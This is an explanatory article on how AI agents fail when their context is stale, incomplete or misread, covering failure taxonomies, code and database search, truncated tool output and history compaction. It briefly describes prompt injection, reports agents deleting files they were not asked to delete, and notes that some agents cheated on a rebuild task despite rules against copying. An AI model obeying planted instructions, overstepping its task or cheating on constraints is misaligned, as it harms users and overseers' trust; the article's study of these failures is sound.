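# Context failure in AI agents: acting on stale, incomplete or misunderstood information

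## What an AI agent knows when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. Agents write research reports, place orders in online shops and develop software. The model acts on a written account of the file it edits or the server it restarts, with no direct view of either. Context failure is the wrong action or answer that results when this account is out of date or lacks a fact the action depends on, or when the model misreads it. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) list misread tool output and outdated assumptions about a file system among the ways agents go wrong even though their steps seem reasonable.

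### The loop

The harness is the program around the model that runs its tools and controls what enters the model's input. At the start of a run, it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as the sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that goes into the model as input for one step. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can accept at once.

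The model responds with text. If it has finished, the text is its reply to the user. If it has not, the text is a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments, for instance a command to run or a file to open. The model cannot run anything itself. The harness receives the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verification happens inside the loop too: the agent verifies by calling another tool, such as a test or a status check, and gets back more text. (Usage is a little loose here. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, "harness" is simply another word for the agent.)

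Only the context carries information from one step to the next. *CTXAgent* (2026), a design for agents that manage their own context, includes a reminder to the model that every round trip re-sends the whole context. Training gives a model a lot of general knowledge, such as the usual command for restarting a service on a Linux machine, but it cannot supply the name of the machine on which one company's billing service was running this morning.

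Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step t as

Cₜ = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where p is the prompt, each a is an action (a tool call) and each o is the observation that came back. The next action depends on this context alone: aₜ = π(Cₜ), where π stands for the model with its fixed weights, plus some randomness if the model samples its output. The state of the world appears nowhere on the right-hand side. It can influence the action only through the observations, and the observation from step 3 describes the world as it was at step 3. Liu and colleagues therefore treat observations as snapshots, and call one stale when a fresh reading of the same source would no longer match it.

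An AI agent acts under what decision theorists call partial observability. It gets signs of the state of the world but never the state itself, so it responds the same way to different situations that produce the same signs. People face this too, but an office administrator may overhear, without asking, that the database is moving on Thursday. An agent learns of the move only if someone puts it in the prompt or a tool call happens to return it.

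### Between the world and the action

A fact can be lost at several points before it reaches the model. A tool reports only part of the state of the world, at one moment, and only what its permissions let it reach. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes how the harness then turns the result into text, cuts the text to a budget, and keeps or drops parts of it as the run goes on. Commercial harnesses also manage context. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the loop in OpenAI's coding agent includes strategies for doing so, some of which came out of bugs that users had reported. The formula above is therefore an idealisation, since an observation in the context may be shorter than what the tool produced and may be gone ten steps later.

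The model does not necessarily use all the text that reaches it. A line in the context can have no effect on the next action, or the wrong effect. When a run goes wrong, it helps to distinguish between the state of the world, the tool's report, the text that the harness passed on, and the part of that text that shaped the action.

### Stale, incomplete, misunderstood

Suppose an engineer changes the settings of a billing service and asks an agent to restart the service so that the new settings take effect. The agent sends a restart command, the command succeeds, and the agent reports success. This could be a mistake in at least three ways.

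In the stale version, the agent lists the company's machines at the start of the run and finds the billing service on machine A. Twenty minutes later, while the agent is busy with something else, a colleague moves the service to machine B and leaves an old copy on A as a backup. The listing was correct when the tool produced it, but the agent then restarts the old copy on A, and bills still go out under the old settings.

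In the incomplete version, the service is on machine A, as listed, but every night between two and four it runs a job that charges customers. Restarting the service during those hours cuts the job off halfway. The operations staff all know this, but the information isn't in any file or tool output, so the agent restarts the service at half past two.

In the version where the agent misunderstands its information, the listing is current and has everything the agent needs. It has one row for production, the live system that customers use, and one for staging, the copy used for testing. The engineer asked for staging, but the agent mistakes the production row for the staging row and interrupts the live service.

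Separating these cases matters because they need different fixes. A fresh listing prevents the stale error. It doesn't protect the nightly job, because the listing never contained that fact and somebody has to write it down first. Fixing the misread row requires neither newer nor additional information, though a clearer layout might help, as might a check that blocks production restarts without confirmation. One rough way to tell the cases apart is to give the same context to a careful person who knows nothing else. That person would pick the right row but would probably interrupt the nightly job, just as the agent did. With the stale listing, the person might make the same mistake as the agent, or might notice that the listing is twenty minutes old and look again.

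Other failures cause the same damage as context failure. An agent can make a reasoning error on good information. For example, the context states correctly that two of the service's three copies must stay up, and the agent repeats this correctly in its notes but then restarts two copies at once. An agent can also break a rule it has just mentioned in its written reasoning, such as by restarting a service at three when its instructions forbid restarts before six in the evening. Better information would not have prevented that. A third case is planted text, which security researchers call prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an agent will follow them. Context failure can happen without an attacker, but in prompt injection someone makes the context misleading on purpose and will adapt to whatever defence the developer builds.

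A mistake can be both a context failure and a failure of judgement. Suppose that the stale listing shows when the tool produced it, and that the standing instructions warn that services move between machines during the day. The agent then had good reason to doubt the listing but failed to recognise it. A fresh listing would still have prevented the mistake, so it remains a context failure, but the agent also misjudged the information it had. A description of the mistake is better if it includes both causes.

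### Two ways of sorting failures

Researchers who study failed runs have drawn these distinctions differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that uses a language model to judge from the record of a run what went wrong and at which step. Its scheme has ten failure modes, three of which concern context. In the summary descriptions, *insufficient context* means essential information was missing from the model's input, *wrong context* means the agent used irrelevant, invalid or misleading information, and *context miss* means it overlooked relevant information in its history. Failure to follow instructions is a separate mode.

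The tool's tests are narrower than these descriptions. It applies the label "insufficient context" only if the agent said that information was missing and the judge confirms that it was. If the information was actually there, the label is "context miss", which also covers firm conclusions that cite no evidence from the context. For "wrong context", the judge checks whether the agent acted on an ambiguous request without asking for clarification, or made a claim about earlier messages or tool results that do not appear in the record.

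An agent that notices a gap and reports it is comparatively safe. In the restart example, the agent that interrupted the nightly job noticed and reported nothing, so the test for insufficient context misses it. The run might still count as a context miss, since the agent was confident without evidence, although the formula for that mode, taken literally, also covers only steps at which the agent reported missing information. The tests also miss the stale listing, because "Billing runs on machine A" appears in the record and the claim therefore looks well founded. All three tests compare parts of the record with each other, not with the world. This is understandable for a tool that works on recordings, because the world has usually changed by the time anyone runs the diagnosis. But a count of "insufficient context" under this scheme can omit runs in which a fact was missing.

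*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from harm and works backwards, on the model of aviation accident investigation. It assumes that an incident has a chain of causes, which it sorts into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code of the harness), contextual factors (the definition of the task, the tools, the information) and cognitive errors. Contextual factors include outdated information, information that nobody has recorded or that the agent cannot reach, and prompt injection. In one example, a customer support agent looks up a customer's order history before it gives advice. The order service limits the number of requests, so the lookup sometimes fails, and the agent then gives generic advice instead. Overlooking or misreading a text that the agent did have is a cognitive error, a label the paper applies to observable behaviour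 without assuming a humanlike mind behind it.

Neither work contains the restart example, but their definitions place it roughly as follows.

| Version of the restart | Bi and colleagues: description | Bi and colleagues: test | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale: the service has moved | Wrong context | Probably no label, since the listing is in the record | Contextual: outdated information |
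| Incomplete: nobody recorded the nightly job | Insufficient context | No such label unless the agent reports a gap | Contextual: no information on the point; cognitive: conclusion from too little information |
| Misunderstood: wrong row | Context miss | Wrong context, if the agent writes its misreading down as a fact | Cognitive: misinterpretation |

The scheme of Ezell and colleagues suits the subject better in one respect, because it allows an incident to have several causes, so analysts don't have to choose just one in borderline cases. They admit that the line between system and context can blur, and advise analysts to put a factor in whichever category best points to a remedy. But context failure has no single place in the scheme. If the harness cuts off half of an error message, the cause counts as a system factor, even though the agent's problem is missing information.

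### Why the same run gets different labels

Two people using the same scheme may still classify a run differently. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented an argument, the outside service may have been down, or the agent may have failed to check a malformed response from the service. Each cause gets a different label, but the visible symptom is much the same. To test the labels' reliability, they had a second person classify 150 failures from the software site GitHub and 80 from the research literature without seeing the first person's labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the type of failure, kappa was 0.65 on the GitHub cases and 0.72 on the literature cases. In a pilot round, before they refined their rules for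 borderline cases, it had been only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Automated judges do considerably worse. Bi and colleagues injected a known failure into each of a set of successful runs, which gave them 303 recordings to test judges on. A language model with the list of failure modes in its prompt identified the right one in 18 to 21 percent of cases. AgentScope reached 42 to 46 percent, but the scoring was generous because a case counted as correct if any of the modes it proposed was right. These figures come from GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which are no longer the newest models. However, GPT-5.1 was no better than the older GPT-4o as an unaided judge, so stronger models may not solve the problem by themselves.

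Runs that fail on their own are messier than runs with one injected fault. Bi and colleagues describe a run in which a browsing agent retrieved a page of search results at step 4 but none of the details it needed. At steps 11 and 15 it was clicking repeatedly on the same page to no effect. The run ended when a content filter rejected a request. The failure could be attributed to missing information, a loop or a software error. The annotators marked step 4 because they generally marked the first mistake. AgentScope instead identifies the error that best explains the bad outcome, which here points to the loop.

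The label also depends on which records survive. Ezell and colleagues match records to the causes they help identify. User prompts and outside information help identify contextual factors, logs of the harness's components help identify system factors, and the model's written reasoning helps with all of them, though they caution that it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action. Shah and colleagues examined 385 faults from 40 agent projects and found that weak error handling and limited logging hide the causes of many. Sehgal and colleagues note that a run log contains what a tool delivered to the model but not what the tool produced, so reading the log cannot reveal information lost between the two. Public bug reports are also skewed. In the data of Li and colleagues, failures of outside services and tools make up 26.3 percent of the GitHub cases and 2.8 percent of those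 from the literature, while misinterpretation of what the agent perceived makes up 1.0 and 8.6 percent respectively. They warn that the difference may reflect what each source makes visible, which seems likely because a service that is down produces an error message, while a restart on the wrong machine produces a message of success.

The diagnosis of a failure can depend on what was logged. Suppose, in another version of the restart, that the engineer's first message says nobody may restart the service before 6 p.m. Forty steps later the harness drops that message from the context to save room, and at 3 p.m. the agent restarts the service. The saved conversation still contains the instruction, so an investigator who has only that record will conclude that the agent disobeyed. One who has the exact text given to the model at that step will see that the context was incomplete. Diagnosing the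 stale listing also requires a record of the system itself, because no copy of the context can show where the service really was at the moment of the restart. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep such records, with details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it.

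## Finding the right files and data

When an agent fixes a bug, much of what it needs to know is already in the repository (the folder that holds a project's code, tests and settings). None of it is in the context until the agent opens a file, so an agent that opens the wrong files acts on incomplete information even though the right information was available. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) used 499 of them and counted almost 3,900 file paths per repository on average. The human developers' fixes changed an average of 1.24 code files.

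### How a coding agent searches

Agents mostly search with the commands a programmer would type into a terminal. In Al Awad and Ivanov's experiments, they could list a folder (`ls`), find files by name (`find`), search for text (`grep`), print a file (`cat`) or print selected lines (`sed -n`). In a hypothetical online shop's repository, an agent might use these commands to investigate a customer's complaint that "the postage looks wrong".

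The agent lists the top folder and sees `checkout`, `jobs`, `payments`, `shipping` and `shipping2`. These names don't show which code the live shop runs. `shipping2` could be the replacement for `shipping` or an experiment abandoned years ago. If the agent guesses wrong, it repairs an unused copy, and its tests of that copy pass. Agents do confuse files in practice. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, on file-management tasks such as deleting a stray file planted in a folder. Across three models for each agent, between 8 and 24 percent of runs deleted a file that the task didn't ask the agent to delete.

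Text search depends on guessing the right word. The complaint says "postage" but the shop's programmers wrote `shipping_cost`, so a search for "postage" finds only the template of a confirmation email. A search for `shipping_cost` finds two definitions, one in each shipping folder. *FastCode* (2026), a design for code search, initially gives the agent only file paths and the number of matches in each, which saves room in the context. The agent favours files with many matches, but in the shop the abandoned copy might have the most. FastCode also follows links between pieces of code, such as function calls, to find related code that shares no words with the query. Another remedy is a search tool that accepts plain language. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), agents with such a tool found more of the highly relevant files than agents limited to terminal commands, but a larger share of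 what they read was irrelevant.

Long files take up a lot of context, so agents often read only part of one. If the function `shipping_cost` runs from line 60 to 110 and the agent prints lines 1 to 80, it misses the statement on line 104 that waives the charge for large orders. The harness may shorten the output further.

An agent can move from a function to the code that the function uses or to the code that calls it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a lookup can start from the wrong item, follow the wrong relationship or stop one step too early. Some tools answer from an index, a map of the code that a program builds in advance. If nobody checks the index against the repository after a change, its answers describe an earlier version of the code. Even an up-to-date index can omit a caller if the calling code works out the function's name only when it runs.

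The agent has to decide when it has seen enough, and nothing in the repository shows when that is. It might stop after a fixed number of steps, when it finds no new kind of relationship, or when its list of candidate files is as long as the repair stage can handle. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, no one rule works best across repositories. In one benchmark configuration it discusses, searching longer kept improving the choice of files but seemed to make the repair itself harder. *The Missing Complement* (2026) defines the target as the smallest set of unread code that provides everything the next decision still requires, which changes with every step. In tests on 500 moments from real agent runs, even the strongest search method often returned an incomplete set when a decision had several requirements.

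### A patch that passes its test

Suppose the complaint is that shipping for three parcels at €1.10 each appears as €3.3000000000000003. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and `shipping_cost` multiplies them. The agent decides to make the function return whole cents, which is a common fix. It searches all the Python files for the function's name, finds one caller, the checkout page, and changes both the function and the page. It also updates the function's test to expect 330 instead of 3.3. The test passes and the checkout page shows €3.30.

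The shop also has a nightly job that refunds shipping on returned orders. The job's code doesn't mention `shipping_cost` because it reads the function's name from a settings file, `refunds.yaml`. The agent's search skipped that file because it isn't a Python file. That night the job gets the number 330, treats it as euros and refunds €330 instead of €3.30. Searching all file types would have revealed the problem, but running every test in the repository would not, because the refund test replaces the real function with a stand-in that always returns 3.3.

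Even if the agent finds the refund job and updates it correctly, the patch can still be wrong. The shop's accountants must approve any code that rounds money, so the programmers keep all such code in `payments/money.py`, but nobody has written this rule down. The patch rounds money in `shipping`, which the accountants never look at. Every test passes and every customer pays the right amount, but the accountants' approval no longer covers all the rounding. The agent cannot find the rule by searching. At best, it could suspect that the rule exists if it noticed that every other conversion to cents is in the same file.

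Agents often overlook existing code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), even the strongest configuration failed to reuse 24.3 percent of the repository functions it should have built on, although the task description listed them. It also missed 13.6 percent of the functions it had written in earlier turns. Configurations that read more code per turn generally reused more of the repository, but too little reading did not explain why agents failed to reuse their own functions. When an agent writes a second version of a function, later searches can also turn up the duplicate.

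*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which models failed to read all the relevant code in Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to add a parameter to all of Django's database constraints, which are rules about what a table may contain. The models changed the main definition and the variants in the same part of the repository. They consistently missed one variant in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. The patched code worked with the default database settings but broke with PostgreSQL.

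### What goes wrong in failed repairs

Jiang and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and gave each to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, three times per model. They used a simple agent that works through terminal commands, so that the results would depend mainly on the models. Of the 900 attempts, 657 passed all the tests. Three of the researchers examined the other 243 by hand. They compared each patch with the human-written one, traced the run back to the earliest decisive mistake, and gave each failure a single label.

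The largest group, 90 failures (37 percent), came from faulty strategy or logic, such as a fix that covers only some of the required behaviour. Another 71 (29.2 percent) came from failing to understand the problem. A further 61 (25 percent) appeared at the testing stage, and 40 of these were patches that the researchers considered reasonable but the tests rejected. Only 17 (7 percent), including the Django case, were failures of localisation, which means finding the places to change. The remaining four were failed edits and commands.

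The researchers conclude that finding the fault, or localisation, is no longer a main obstacle, though they add that it is not solved. Their labels probably understate how often agents lacked information, because a failure counts as localisation only if the agent neither inspected nor changed a necessary part of the code. In one task from Astropy, a library for astronomers, Claude correctly changed the code that writes a table with extra header rows, but not the code that reads tables. The reading code still expected the data to start at the old position, so it crashed on the new files. The researchers labelled this failure incomplete logic, although the patch changed only one of two pieces of code that depend on each other.

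Information was also missing in failures with other labels. Among the failures of understanding, 44 involve misinterpretation or a lack of specialist knowledge, often about rules that appear in neither the issue nor the code. In 27 more, the agent followed a misleading suggestion in the issue or an old "to do" comment in the code. Some rejected patches failed because the tests required something that was missing from the issue. One issue, for example, was a request to fix one type of error, but the tests also checked a second. When Jiang and colleagues repeated this task with a warning that issue descriptions may be incomplete and that hidden tests often check more, all three models handled both errors. Similar changes to the prompt did not help when specialist knowledge was missing, and the researchers recommend giving agents access to outside documentation.

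The low share for localisation may not carry over to private code. SWE-bench Verified draws on well-known public projects, so the models may have seen the code in training and partly know its layout. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., September 2025) raised this concern about public benchmarks and introduced a harder one to reduce it. Its public part has 731 tasks, and across the whole benchmark the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files.

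The paper's analysis of failures is now mainly of historical interest. In its text, context overflow accounts for 35.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's failures and endless file reading for 17.0 percent, the latter meaning that an agent keeps searching and rereading but never starts on a fix. The paper's table instead lists 171 and 101 of 533 failures, or about 32 and 19 percent. Only five failures are labeled "incorrect file".

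GPT-5 assigned these labels after reading only the last 20 turns of each run, and the runs were limited to 50 turns and $2. Under those limits, Sonnet 4 solved 17.6 percent of the public tasks, compared with 42.7 percent in the paper's main results, so some of the failures may be due more to the limits than to the model. The tasks are also in doubt, since in July 2026 OpenAI reportedly judged about 30 percent of the public ones to be broken. The analysis still shows that an agent can fail by searching too much as well as too little.

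### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) directly measures how much of the relevant code an agent finds, which a label on a failed run doesn't show. It covers 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, experienced developers traced the code that the human fix depends on, aiming for the smallest set needed to solve the problem. They then checked most sets by giving a model only that code to see whether it could write a patch that passed the tests.

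The main comparison uses 500 of the tasks and the same simple agent that Jiang and colleagues chose. Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved code that was needed.

| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
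| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |

GPT-5, the best model at finding the needed lines, still missed about two-fifths of them. More elaborate search methods did not clearly help. Four more complex agents using GPT-5 found between 46 and 58 percent of the lines, fewer than the simple agent.

These figures probably make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. The benchmark uses hard tasks with changes spread over many files, and the models date from 2025. The scores also appear to cover only the code an agent had settled on just before submitting its patch, so they can omit code it opened and then set aside. All four models failed to use some of the code they had retrieved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 lost the most. Better search would not close that part of the gap. Gemini solved 36 percent of the tasks while finding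 31 percent of the lines, so an agent can evidently sometimes manage without code labeled necessary in the benchmark.

The results of ContextBench and the study by Jiang and colleagues are easier to reconcile if we distinguish finding one right file from finding all of them. Al Awad and Ivanov measured both with five small open models. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 500 more from other repositories, the models named at least one right file among their first three guesses in 65 to 84 percent of cases, but named exactly the right set in only 30 to 57 percent. An exact match is a strict test, because an extra file counts as an error and a good fix may change different files from the historical one. The agent that writes the patch may also recover from a missing file, but only if it can open files that aren't on the list.

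Choosing the right files is not enough either. *SHERLOC* (2026), a tool that points repair agents to suspect code, identified exactly the right files in 371 tasks. In 144 of these, the sections it highlighted also covered every place that the human fix changed, and repair agents succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts. In the other 227, the sections were incomplete and the success rate was 59.9 percent. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since a fix with many separate edits is harder both to cover and to write. But the gap appears with all five models tested and with both repair agents, so incomplete coverage is at least a warning sign that a repair may fail.

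Do and colleagues instead attribute many of these errors to agents misusing tools they already have, and argue that better prompting alone will not fix this. In their file-management tasks, a language model judge found a reading error in 39 to 64 percent of runs, though it counted unnecessary reading as well as missed files. A set of guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour of all kinds by 52 percent for smolagents and 32 percent for OpenHands. This explanation fits the refund example, in which one broader search would have been enough, but better tool use would not help with the accountants' rule.

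### Tables, fields and join keys

Agents that answer questions about data also have to search, often with fewer clues. A database consists of tables, and each table has fields such as a date or a price. To combine two tables, the agent needs a join key, a field that identifies the same thing in both. Suppose a manager asks how many customers complained after a late delivery. The sales database and the support database both have a field called `customer_id`, but each system numbers its customers separately, so customer 512 in sales is a different person from customer 512 in support. If the agent uses this field as the join key, the query matches deliveries with complaints from the wrong customers, but it still runs without an error and returns a plausible number.

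*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares three OpenAI models on this kind of work: o3 from early 2025, GPT-5 from mid-2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol from mid-2026. Each model ran in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and answered questions from two benchmarks. TAG-Bench questions combine exact calculation over databases with general knowledge, while Data-Agent Benchmark (DAB) questions require several steps of analysis over scattered company data. On DAB, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was more than 35 percentage points higher than o3's, and it used about a quarter as many turns per question.

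Errors in running tools and commands declined as the models improved. Over 60 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from misreading the question or using an unsuitable substitute measure; choosing the wrong source, table or field; or mismatching records and join keys. Patel and colleagues call these failures semantic misinterpretation and regard them as gaps in knowledge of the particular data.

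GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels behind this figure, including those for its own failures, and automated judges have done poorly at such work elsewhere. The figure is also a share, so it can rise while the number of cases falls if other errors are disappearing faster. The category also combines incomplete information with misunderstood information. For example, if a company defines active customers as those who bought something in the last 90 days, an agent that counts every open account may never have seen the definition, or may have seen it and ignored it.

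### Notes that the agent writes for itself

An agent that starts each question from scratch has to work out what the tables mean every time. Patel and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do some of this work in advance. They gave it 12 sample queries and access to all the databases in DAB, and asked it to write notes. They then added the notes to the prompt for the remaining questions, which it had not used to write them.

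Notes written to improve accuracy raised it by 19 percentage points over the same agent without notes. They took 165 seconds and cost $1.09 to produce, and were about 2.5 kilobytes long, roughly a page. Notes on the schema, the layout of the tables and fields, were 162 kilobytes long, took almost an hour and cost $9.60. With the schema notes, the agent spent fewer turns exploring the databases, but its accuracy fell slightly. Patel and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on the notes too heavily, or that the notes fitted the 12 samples too closely.

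Building the notes is only part of the expense, because the agent's harness also sends them to the model with every question. Even a version designed to save time made answers slower than having no notes. The experiment covered only 12 datasets, whereas a large company may have thousands of tables. Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), material from earlier tasks helped on related ones only when it was short and well chosen. When agents retrieved it freely, they often gained little and sometimes did worse.

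### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Patel and colleagues expect better models to replace much of what people now build around them. With o3, the general coding agent lost to a system designed by database specialists on TAG-Bench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat the specialist systems on both benchmarks and came close to expert-written queries on TAG-Bench. If models can now handle planning, debugging and checking themselves, they might take over search too. The agent also wrote its own notes, and a stronger model would presumably write better ones.

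Their opposing argument is that a model can't work out from general ability alone which of a company's revenue tables the finance department treats as official. That fact is specific to the company, may change next month and often isn't written down. As models improve, they spend a growing share of their effort finding out what data exists and what it means.

The experiment with notes supports this only in part. The model gained 19 points without any change to its abilities, which shows how much local knowledge matters. But it wrote the notes from databases and sample queries that it could already read, so a stronger model might find some of the same information while answering a single question. Failures of search therefore seem likely to become rarer, but this gives no reason to expect fewer failures caused by facts that nobody recorded, such as the accountants' rule about rounding.

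Notes also need upkeep. Patel and colleagues point out that a change to one table or business definition can invalidate notes that never mention it. If the company in the earlier example shortens the period from 90 days to 60, a note listing last year's active customers by region becomes wrong, even though the note contains neither number.

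## Information lost between the tool and the model

An agent can query the right table with the right join key and still act on incomplete information, because the harness may pass on only part of the result. Sehgal and colleagues measured this loss in an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. They injected a fault into a running system, recorded the activity of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and asked the agent to identify the cause. Across 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of the 11,189 tool results, about a third, before they reached the model, even though the longest prompt filled only 5.75 percent of the model's context window.

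### From result to decision

Sehgal and colleagues describe the route from a tool to a decision as a pipeline with five boundaries. A tool *produces* a result, and the harness *delivers* it to the model as text, within a length limit. The agent splits its investigation among several workers, and each worker *acts* on what it receives for a limited number of turns. The harness *retains* a limited amount of the worker's history. The worker must then *transfer* its findings to the part of the system that writes the verdict, and anything useful for later runs must *persist* after the current run ends.

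The text cut from tool results was lost on its way to the model. In a separate test with 554 workers, 51 percent stopped at exactly the turn limit, so they left some work undone. Reporting findings was voluntary, and 98 workers reported nothing, which looked the same as finding nothing. Retaining text wasted tokens but lost no evidence. When the researchers raised the limit from 80,000 to 150,000 characters, one run used 545,000 tokens instead of 303,000. They carried nothing over between runs because they wanted the runs to be independent. In ordinary use, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions has to relearn the rules of a shared computing cluster every time.

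### Cutting by position

Many tools return JSON, a text format that stores data under named keys. Here is a made-up listing of the programs on one machine, 129 characters long:

```
{"started":[{"name":"backup","cpu":2},{"name":"report","cpu":3}],"running":[{"name":"web","cpu":11},{"name":"billing","cpu":96}]}
```

The key `started` holds programs that started in the last hour, and `running` holds those that were running already. The billing service is the problem, since it is using 96 percent of the processor. If the harness keeps only the first 80 characters, the model receives this:

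```
{"started":[{"name":"backup","cpu":2},{"name":"report","cpu":3}],"running":[{"na
```

The cut keeps both records under `started` and removes both under `running`. The text is also no longer valid JSON, because the closing brackets are missing. If the tool had listed `running` first, the same cut would have kept the billing service and removed the new programs.

A cut by whole records removes complete entries from the lists until the result fits:

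```
{"started":[{"name":"backup","cpu":2}],"running":[{"name":"web","cpu":11}]}
```

This is valid JSON and shows the model that both lists exist, but the billing service is still missing because it came second in its list. The tool could sort the programs by processor use before shortening the list, or include a count of the omitted records so that the agent can request the rest.

The harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied cut tool results by position, and every result it cut became invalid JSON. Within the cut results, the list of processes that had started during the recording reached the model in 99.3 percent of 742 calls. The list next to it, which covered already-running containers (packaged programs that run separately from each other), reached the model in 4.7 percent. The agent also did better on faults that started a new process, scoring between 40 and 55 out of 60, than on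 faults in containers that were already running, where it scored between 0 and 24.

Real systems can produce much longer results. For one recording from a deployment with 21 containers, the listing was 33,370 characters long, but the limit was 6,000. Truncation kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence of the fault.

The researchers also read the code of seven agent frameworks (libraries for building agents). One of them, langchain-core, kept only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deleted the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three frameworks did not shorten tool output, so only the context window limited its length. They found a safer method only in a component for running terminal commands, which removed whole lines and marked the cut.

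### What the cut cost

The match between missing data and wrong answers does not prove that the cut caused the errors. When Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness, they also added two new analysis tools, so any improvement could have come from those. They therefore wrote down their predictions and ran an experiment that kept the agent, model, tools and task the same while putting the defects back one at a time.

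The main results are for faults that started a new process. *Yield* is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran.

| Harness | Correct answers | Tool calls (median) | Computations (median) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Cut by position | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut by position, keys in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
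| Keys in reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

The defect made the agent run more computations but did not make it less accurate. The agent recorded a median of 11 findings in each of the first three rows, so yield fell only because of the extra computations.

The researchers had expected reversing the keys to reduce accuracy, because it moved the list with the culprit to the end, where the cut would delete it. The culprit disappeared from every listing, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. It was the busiest process in the recording, with 14 percent of all kernel events, so it appeared at the top of every sorted table the agent made. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that a cut causes errors only if the agent has no other way to find the answer. This would be the case if the cut removed a quiet program that appears in only one list.

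They tested such a case on the recording with 21 containers. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut by position. This fits their explanation, but the numbers are very small. If the three successes were spread at random over the 11 runs, all three would land in the repaired group about one time in eight. The repaired harness also had a larger turn limit, which may have helped. Its three failures were not caused by lost data.

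The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of task, and the controlled runs reuse just five recordings for each type of fault. Sehgal and colleagues say they have not settled whether the cut caused the original gap in accuracy. The data loss itself is much more certain, because anyone can repeat the cut on the same text and get the same result.

### Summaries of long histories

When an agent's history approaches the limit of the context window, many harnesses have a model summarise it, then discard the original and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that the summary is fixed before the next question arrives, so the model has to predict which details will matter. *KVMem* (2026) adds that two different histories can produce the same summary, and the model then cannot tell them apart. According to *Facts as First Class Objects*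 (2026), exact numbers and exceptions to rules are among the first details lost.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with at least one compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction and judged whether the next summary still conveyed them. The summaries omitted 19 percent of the constraints, or 24.5 percent according to a different judge. They omitted 6.2 percent of requirements about what to build, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work (such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8 percent of limits on what the agent may change.

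One likely reason is that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue. An agent can also work out a lot about what it is building from its unfinished code, but the code won't show that the user wanted to review each phase.

Salle and colleagues found the same weakness in a test where agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task has three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness's instructions were to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. This difference between models may explain part of the rise, since the runs with the most summaries came mostly from GPT models.

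Task scores mostly didn't reflect these losses. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, didn't measurably change the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

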